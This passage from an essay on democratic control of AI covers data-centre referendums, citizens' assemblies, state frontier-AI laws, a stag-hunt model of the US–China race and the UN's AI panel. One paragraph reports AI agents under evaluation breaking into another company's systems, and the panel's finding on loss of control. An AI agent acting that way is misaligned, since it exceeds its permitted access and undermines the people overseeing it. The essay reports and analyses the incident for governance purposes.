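Towns now use similar powers over the data centres that train and run AI models. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large project. In 2026, voters often made the decision themselves, and on 3 November they decided 41 local measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election website Ballotpedia, lists these measures by type.

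| What the measures would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without binding anyone | 2 | Passed |
| Rezone land or otherwise help a project | 6 | Defeated |
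| Express support, without binding anyone | 7 | Defeated |
| Require stricter review of large developments | 1 | Defeated |

Opponents of data centres won all of these except the last. In Harwood, North Dakota, voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a proposal for independent technical reviews, public hearings and written findings. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the mayor disputed that description of the result. The measure would not have affected the large data centre already planned there.

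Voters chose restriction in 46 of 47 data centre measures up to mid-November, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. On 1 December, however, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. They were voting on how to finance the project, not on whether it should exist.

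Citizens started more than half of November's measures, and people seldom collect signatures unless someone objects to a project, so these results do not mean that 46 out of 49 American towns would reject a data centre. Still, opposition goes well beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans polled that October favoured a temporary ban on new construction. People worried about electricity, water, land and noise, while supporters pointed to jobs, investment and tax revenue.

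Many local governments have acted without a public vote. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction, usually to write standards first. More than 25 towns in New Jersey had banned data centres. One of them, Andover, had planned to welcome a data centre until residents berated officials at a meeting. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the mayor's conclusion that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness". The officials were responding to their constituents, but the angry residents at a meeting may not represent the whole town. A referendum would also have counted residents who stayed at home that night but cared enough to vote.

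A local vote may also come too late. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters banned data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis, which was already building one ten times that size, sued nine days later. It argues that a city cannot withdraw permits after a company has relied on them, as Prologis did by spending more than $42 million (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre because the developers had applied before the city tightened its zoning rules.

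Developers have reason to want this protection, since few would build a hospital or a block of flats if next year's voters could forbid it halfway through. But it also gives a company a reason to start building before the neighbours notice, so a town that wants a real choice has to vote before it issues permits. Cambridge paused the risky experiments while it asked questions about them. Developers are challenging such pauses too, with mixed success. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge, though the developer may be able to file again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

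A local veto can also shift the burden to another community. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and traces much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from an xAI facility. If organised towns refuse, developers may turn to places with less money for lawyers. A state could reduce this problem by setting statewide minimum standards for noise, water and electricity costs, and letting towns add to them.

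None of these votes decided what an AI model may do. A company that loses a site in Ohio can train the same model in Texas, and the model will still affect people in Ohio. Enough refusals could slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but they would slow medical research as well as bioweapons research.

### A nuclear plant that never started

A national referendum can bind a whole country. In 1978 Austria had just finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported it but faced growing protests, and parliament let the voters decide. On 5 November they rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The next month parliament passed a law forbidding nuclear power stations unless a referendum approved them, and Zwentendorf never produced nuclear power.

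The vote was also about Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed, and won a larger majority the following year.

Turnout was 64%, so fewer than a third of eligible voters stopped a finished power station. Those who stayed at home had the same right to vote as everyone else, so the small share does not make the result unfair. A minimum turnout can make matters worse. Suppose that out of 100 eligible voters, 45 support a ban and 20 oppose it. If all 65 vote, the ban passes. But if the law requires a turnout of 50%, the opponents can defeat the ban by staying at home, which lowers turnout to 45%.

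Austrians answered a clear question, and their government obeyed. But they voted only after the country had spent billions of schillings on the plant. An earlier vote would have been much cheaper, although people might have known less about what they were rejecting. The referendum also bound only Austria, and neighbouring countries went on building reactors near its borders.

### What happens in a citizens' assembly?

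A referendum lets everyone decide but gives nobody much reason to study the question. A citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to learn about an issue and deliberate, asks a great deal of a few people. It usually works like this:

1. A government or parliament sets a question and says what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households.
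3. From the people who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
4. Members hear from experts, campaigners and people with direct experience, and question them.
5. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with trained facilitators who stop a few people from dominating.
6. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish a report, to which the government replies.

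For example, if 20,000 households receive an invitation and 4% accept, the organisers can choose 100 members from 800 volunteers. They can correct for having too many pensioners among the 800, but it is much harder to correct for everyone in the pool being willing to give up several weekends to talk about politics. Paying members and providing childcare help reduce this bias.

Denmark developed a smaller version, the consensus conference, in the 1980s. The Danish Board of Technology, a body that parliament had set up, recruited a panel of about 14 lay people. Over two weekends they learned the basics, wrote their own questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote a report and read it aloud. Experts could correct mistakes of fact but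 could not change the panel's conclusions.

The first such conference, in 1987, dealt with genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. Its panel opposed genetic engineering of animals, and parliament then kept that work out of a national research programme. The Danish method gives organisers less chance to steer the result than one in which they pick all the witnesses. But fourteen people are far too few to represent a country statistically, so their report is more useful as a set of reasons that legislators might not have considered than as an estimate of public opinion.

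South Korea used a larger panel in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The new president had promised to cancel them, but construction was well under way. The government paused the work for about three months while some 470 citizens studied the arguments. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to almost 60%, largely because undecided people made up their minds. A majority of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The president accepted both conclusions, though the first contradicted his promise.

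Participants in such exercises generally learn something. In deliberative polls, a similar method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, people answer the same questions before and after the event, and they usually get more of the factual ones right the second time. In polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. A change of opinion does not prove that the new opinion is better, since biased briefings would change minds too, so opposing sides should check the briefing materials beforehand.

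Governments often act on the advice from deliberative processes. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, examined 55 such processes whose outcomes it could trace. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases and none of them in about a tenth. The true rate could be lower, because governments may be more likely to keep records of advice they followed. Many of these processes also dealt with local planning, where officials can accept recommendations without annoying a powerful industry.

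Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France had very different results. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of those voting favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament called a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The French assembly, made up of 150 citizens, relied mostly on President Macron's promise to pass on its climate proposals "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 proposals almost immediately, and his government weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

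Assemblies have begun to consider AI. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 18 members each, discussed what to do when an accurate AI system cannot explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred a more accurate system to one that could explain itself. They cared much more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Engineers could tell the jurors how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an explanation, but whether to accept that loss was a moral judgement, which the jurors made without difficulty. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 citizens over three weekends to discuss AI policy in the European Union, again only as advisers.

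In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Like Lovely, they think the public should first decide whether to build such powerful AI at all, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies have chosen to hold back. An assembly cannot raise that question if its conveners have already decided which subjects it may discuss.

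The German-speaking community of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, has partly solved this problem. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, which sets the subjects for separate citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. The parliament still makes the final decision, as one would expect, since it is the only one of these bodies that voters elected. A country could give an assembly more power without giving it the final decision, for instance by letting it force a referendum or a recorded vote in parliament on whether to allow a certain kind of AI.

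### Advice that belongs to the legislature

Most decisions about technology will stay with legislators, who cannot spend four months on every question. Dahl's worry that people lose control of what they do not understand applies to legislators too. If they depend on companies or the executive for technical advice, they may not know when that advice is self-serving.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to have its own source of advice on technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff wrote about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to genetic testing, and generally set out options without recommending one. The office could give Congress assessments that the Pentagon was unlikely to volunteer. In 1988, for example, it warned of a significant probability that President Reagan's planned missile shield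 would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

Republicans closed the office in 1995, soon after they won control of Congress. They wanted to show that they could cut their own spending, though the office cost only about $22 million a year. Critics also complained, often rightly, that its studies took too long. A report is little use after the vote, but Congress could have addressed this by asking for shorter reports as well. Congress's audit agency has since rebuilt some of this work. Britain and Germany have similar parliamentary offices, while the Danish Board of Technology lost its state funding at the end of 2011 and continued as a private foundation.

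An advisory office of this kind has no power over anybody, so it cannot become a guardian. It lets elected officials decide with better information. But the legislators it serves can ignore or abolish it, and those who dislike its findings have a reason to.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

A government usually needs a law to make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one on frontier AI.

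California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

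New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and makes similar demands, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect that month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could show whether a company follows its published plan, which the company's own statement cannot. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the law will have the same problem that Karpf raised about evaluators inside AI companies.

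The history of these laws partly supports complaints about capture and delay. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The industry lobbied against it, and the governor signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to cut the fines by 90%. The law will take effect about 18 months after it passed, and companies will have released several generations of models in that time. But the fines and deadlines are public, and a later legislature can tighten both. Legislators could save time by writing thresholds into a statute and letting an agency update them, provided that they can reject the updates.

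In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people are more likely to accept rules on AI if the rules come from institutions they already recognise, with reasons they can understand and a real chance to challenge decisions. Legitimacy here is meant in the sociological sense of public acceptance, not a right to rule. By this standard, California's law does well on recognised institutions, because an elected legislature wrote it, but badly on the chance to challenge decisions. A resident who thinks a company's safety plan is reckless can read it and complain, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

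The federal government may pre-empt these laws, meaning that federal law would override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He cannot repeal state laws by decree, so his administration also wants Congress to override them.

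Supporters of pre-emption argue on commercial grounds that companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. They also have a democratic argument. Because a developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state, California's legislature may end up setting rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in its elections. A national law would give all Americans a say. But this is an argument for replacing state laws with a federal law that does the same job. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, it would take control away from Californians without giving any to people in Ohio.

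In the 1980s, a consulting firm challenged a ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on storing and testing certain toxic chemicals. According to Scheffler, the state's highest court held that federal law did not prevent a city from setting stricter health rules. Congress could follow that model by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as Amodei has proposed for most areas of AI.

### Could an AI regulator work like a central bank?

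Legislators cannot judge every new model themselves, so they will eventually have to delegate. Central banks are the most successful example of handing a powerful tool to experts. Politicians who control interest rates are tempted to cut them before an election and leave the inflation for later. An independent bank can resist that temptation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without clearly slower growth. This does not prove that independence lowered inflation, since countries where the public hates inflation may also be the ones that create independent banks.

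The Bank of England is independent, but its power is still delegated. The elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must write a public letter explaining why. Parliament can change the arrangement by ordinary law. The European Central Bank is closer to guardianship, because its mandate is in a treaty that governments can amend only if all 27 agree.

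Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may hand decisions to people voters cannot remove. Several of his conditions appear below, with a rough judgement of how well a regulator that could block dangerous AI models would meet them.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Blocking AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state a clear goal | Yes, such as 2% inflation | Only for some risks |
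| The public's preferences are reasonably settled | Mostly | On mass killing, yes; on the pace of AI, no |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes, before elections | Probably, if a ban costs jobs or a lead over rivals |
| The agency's tools are likely to work | Fairly well | Unproven |
| The agency need not make big choices about values or who gains and loses | Mostly | Only if its task is narrow |

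A regulator could therefore be firmly independent when it tests whether a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The goal is clear, almost everybody shares it, and a company's friends in government should not be able to alter the result. The regulator should not decide how many jobs AI may replace or how many years of medical progress a country should give up for safety. Those choices would fail Tucker's last condition, and Dahl thought no expert could settle them.

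Even central banks do not stay fully within these limits. After the 2008 financial crisis, several bought huge quantities of bonds, which raised the prices of assets owned mostly by richer people. Tucker worried that central banks were becoming too powerful, partly because elected governments found it convenient to leave hard choices to them. An AI regulator would face the same danger. If Congress told it only to prevent "unacceptable" risks, legislators could take credit for acting and blame the regulator for every unpopular decision.

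Tucker also wants the law to specify in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its powers in a crisis. In Britain, the central bank's experts normally set interest rates, but the finance ministry can take control in "extreme economic circumstances". Its order lapses after 28 days unless parliament approves it. This reverses the usual argument about emergencies by returning the decision to people whom voters can remove. A law that let an agency halt an AI system for 72 hours could likewise require elected representatives to vote on anything longer or more drastic.

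## Can control be democratic at the global level?

A company in California could release an AI model that helps somebody in Europe make a virus, and the virus could kill people in Kenya. Kenyans cannot vote in American elections, and no world electorate exists that could dismiss the company's regulators. Governments could negotiate on everyone's behalf, but many do not answer to their own people. V-Dem estimated that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024.

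### Who should have a say?

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl considered the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. He thought it was probably the best general rule available for deciding whom to include, but less compelling than it looks.

The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect must have a vote on it, nearly everybody would have a vote on nearly everything. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to allow an AI model that could help people make viruses. Forbidding the model would mainly affect the company and its customers, but allowing it could expose anyone on Earth to a virus. Because nobody knows the result before the vote, the legislature would have to include everyone whom any possible result could affect.

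Being affected by a decision also seems too weak a reason to get a vote on it. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman whom several men want to marry. Her choice may change all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. A narrower rule might give a vote only to people whom the decision exposes to serious harm, and would still include the Kenyans.

Other theorists would give a say to everyone who is subject to the rules, because a law that threatens people with punishment needs a justification they can accept as equals. This explains why only Ohio residents vote on Ohio's laws. But it gives an odd result for dangerous technologies. American law on training AI models doesn't bind people in Kenya, so they would have no claim to influence it, even if it failed to prevent their deaths.

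A third view is that states should make global decisions, each acting for its own citizens. Voters can at least identify and dismiss the ministers who negotiate for them, and they can argue about a treaty through the newspapers and parties they share. Dahl wrote in a 1999 essay that international organisations were unlikely ever to be democratic, since citizens already struggle to control their own governments' foreign policy. He preferred to call such organisations bureaucratic bargaining systems. But an autocrat's citizens can't dismiss their negotiator, and giving each state one vote represents people very unequally. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as does India, with more than 1.4 billion.

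Because the Kenyans are exposed to harm, they have a good claim against whoever creates the risk, but a vote is only one way to meet it. Others include a hearing, a warning and compensation. Only states can still enforce a rule on a company, so a workable plan has to go through them. The difficulty is giving people a say that does not depend entirely on how their own government behaves.

### The plan to own the atom

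Governments first tried to put a dangerous technology under global control in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on the subject. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority, led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous nuclear plants itself. It rejected a simple ban backed by inspections because the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to work out what each country intended. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. The authority would also spread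 its plants among many countries, so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN that June. Baruch added that violators must be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of all bombs first, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No plan could work without Soviet consent, so the vote achieved nothing. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

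Each government had asked the other to take the first risk. The Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to outvote them in any new authority, and they did not want foreign inspectors in their closed country. A gentler plan might have failed too, because Stalin was already building a bomb. Ordinary people had no part in either country's proposal.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a more modest task. Countries own their nuclear plants, and the agency uses measurements, seals and cameras to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, while the five nuclear powers it recognises have kept their weapons. The agency's board can report a violator to the Security Council, where those five countries have a veto.

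Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections only partly explain why the number stayed low, because alliances and cost also discouraged countries from building the weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Still, the agency's work shows that rivals will let outsiders into some of their most sensitive buildings if the outsiders' powers are narrow enough.

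### Russell's world government and the scientists' meetings

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted far more than inspections. According to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), Russell argued that science was destabilising society and would bring "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" unless the world met four conditions: a single world government with a monopoly on military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative "in work and play". He thought the world government had to come first, as the basis for the other three.

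That order is the plan's weak point, because a government with all the world's weapons might see no reason to provide the equality and freedom that were supposed to follow. Trying to create such a government was also dangerous. In the late 1940s Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy, a threat that could have started the kind of war he wanted to prevent.

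The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto that Russell and Einstein issued in 1955. Since 1957, scientists from rival countries have met there as individuals, not as delegates. National groups organise the work, and Sundaram notes that their methods, affiliations and funding vary from country to country. The participants could discuss how to verify a test ban, for example, before any official was free to propose it. They probably helped prepare the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests, though their influence is hard to separate from that of public campaigns.

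Pugwash cannot force anyone to do anything, so it poses little danger of becoming a guardian. But it isn't democratic either, because the public did not choose the scientists. Scientists who meet alone may also leave out questions other people would ask. The 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing had about 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist, according to Sundaram, and its agenda omitted biological warfare and gene therapy. Russell did not rely only on scientists. He also set up the Committee of 100, which used civil disobedience to oppose nuclear weapons.

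### A stag hunt between two powers

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, starts from the race among AI companies within the United States, which is itself part of a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

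Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a "stag hunt" than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so stopping the race would seem to require a world authority able to punish whoever races. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. All of them prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others.

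Here is a version for two countries, with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best to slow down if B slows down (4 rather than 3) and to race if B races (2 rather than 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is the better choice for A only if *p* is above two-thirds.

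Verification can help even if it doesn't make A more trusting. Suppose inspectors would catch B cheating early enough for A to start racing again and recover most of the lost ground, so that A gets 1.5 instead of 0. Slowing down is now worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and A should do it if *p* is above one-third. This works without punishing or threatening B, because A loses less if B cheats.

The argument fails if a country values the lead more than shared safety. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be better for A whatever B did. Assurance that B will slow down would then be useless, or even harmful, because it would tell A that B is easy to beat. One such country is enough to spoil the agreement, since the other's best reply is to race as well.

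President Trump has talked as if he were playing this second game. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him in September rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Leaders may say such things as a bargaining position, but if they believe what they say, inspectors alone would not change their minds.

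The size of the danger can turn one game into the other. Suppose the lead is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong, but the race has a probability *r* of ending in a disaster worth −5. Racing against a country that has slowed down is then worth 5 − 10*r*. If *r* is 3%, racing is worth 4.7 and is the better choice. If *r* is 20%, it is worth 3, which gives the stag hunt in the table. The game changes from one to the other at 10%. Two governments with the same ambitions could therefore be in different games because they believed different forecasts, which makes evidence that both trust very valuable.

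Voters could also weaken the incentive to race. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If those voters could punish a president politically for ignoring them, the president would have less to gain from racing. Chinese citizens have much less power to pressure their leaders.

A moderate penalty would also work. If other countries withheld chips or research from any country that raced alone, and this reduced its payoff by 2 points, the tempting 5 would fall to 3. This is coercion, but it requires a coalition with chips or research to withhold rather than a world government.

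An agreement is harder to trust when more parties have to keep it. Suppose six companies must all slow down, and each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others. For any one company, the chance that the other five all keep the agreement is 59% (0.9⁵), which is below the two-thirds needed in the original table.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools the world now lacks for a deliberate slowdown.

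### What would a citizens' assembly add?

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust them, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

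An assembly of ordinary people could not tell whether a data centre in Nevada or Guizhou was secretly training a model, so inspectors would have to find out. The Chinese government would probably care more about the inspectors' access and nationality than about whether the assembly had endorsed them. The assembly would be more useful for setting the thresholds, which rest on moral judgements in which a company or a single government has an obvious interest. If the assembly set the thresholds and inspectors applied them, neither Washington nor Beijing would have written the rules.

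The assembly's independence would depend largely on practical matters, such as who runs the lottery, who pays and who picks the expert witnesses. A lottery in proportion to population would give an assembly of 1,000 people roughly 180 members from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. China's government could threaten the Chinese members, or refuse to let organisers recruit them. Secret ballots would hide members' votes but not what they said in discussion. Companies could use money to influence the assembly, just as they could influence evaluators through their pay.

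Landemore alone had published a more detailed plan in August. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would ideally start with meetings in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time. The plan therefore has three stages:

1. AI chatbots ask huge numbers of users what the technology should do and never do, and companies' models turn the answers into a draft within months.
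2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN would convene it.

The result would be a global constitution for AI with about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. They might also lose access to joint safety research and to chips on favourable terms.

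The first stage would be fast. Landemore notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But it would depend on the companies that the September essay proposes keeping at a distance. Even a billion users are only about an eighth of humanity, and the poorest people are the least likely to be among them. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys of 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. A model summarising everyone's answers could skew them in the same direction. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but argues that many respected constitutions began with exclusions at least as bad, such as that of women. This is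 only partly reassuring, because correcting those exclusions often took more than a century.

### Assemblies that have already met

Organisers have shown that global deliberation is possible, but not that governments will act on the results. In September 2009 the Danish Board of Technology coordinated meetings of about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries on the same day to discuss climate change. About nine in ten thought a deal at the Copenhagen summit that December was urgent, but the summit ended without a binding treaty.

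The Global Assembly of 2021 was much smaller and lasted longer. Its organisers used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world. Community groups in each place recruited candidates, and a second lottery selected 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in sex, age and education. They met online for more than 60 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but had no formal role in the negotiations. A hundred people can bring up experiences that diplomats lack, but most of the world's more than 190 countries had no member.

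Landemore describes a larger exercise, Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, which brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups. Meta chose the subject and decided what to do about the results. Across the European Union, about 2,000 randomly selected people have taken part in ten citizens' panels, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of such methods. The EU already has an elected parliament and common laws through which to act on the panels' advice, an advantage that no global assembly has.

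A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly is being set up, with climate change as its first subject. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues that such a body could also bring the public into decisions about AI. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies part of the UN's talks, and in July it published recommendations for the next round.

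The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on temporary groups chosen by lot, and argues that researchers should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Temporary assemblies are also hard to hold accountable, because their members go home after a few weeks and the billions of people they resemble did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Giving such an assembly the final say over AI would therefore fall short of democratic control, but an assembly could propose a limit that elected legislatures must accept or reject in public.

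### What the UN can do now

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and share lessons.

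The UN (2026) reports that the panel has 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and are led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their preliminary report appeared on 1 July, and governments discussed it at the first dialogue in Geneva the following week. Anyone could contribute in writing before the dialogue, and the organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. This puts the public's role at level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

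In September the panel showed that it could work quickly by assessing an incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

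Findings like these could matter in the stag hunt because they affect how likely each government thinks a disaster is, but only if both sides believe them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and decline if they lose the balance between them. Governments might not read the reports of a panel that ignored them, but trying to please them would make the reports useless.

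Scientific reports also take time, and the UN panel acknowledges that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A global assembly would be even slower in a crisis. But *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear, which does not normally require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. If an assembly decided beforehand what would trigger a halt, inspectors could act within hours.

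### Could the world take its power back?

The UN's bodies are too weak to be dangerous, but a body strong enough to stop the United States or China from training a model could be. Under Baruch's plan, for example, removing the veto would have made the atomic authority more effective but also harder for anyone to overrule. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism".

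People can sometimes flee a bad national government, and other countries can shelter them or impose sanctions. People under a world government would have nowhere to flee. The more completely a global body controlled the world's weapons and computers, the fewer people outside it would be able to take back its authority. Elections for its leaders would help only if the leaders obeyed the results.

States could protect themselves by keeping a right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used this clause while pursuing nuclear weapons. Easy exit keeps the global body answerable to its members but also lets cheats escape its rules. A treaty on AI could reduce this conflict by requiring longer notice, continued inspections during that time, and a halt to any training run above the agreed limit until the country had left. The treaty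 could also expire after, say, five years unless national legislatures renewed it.

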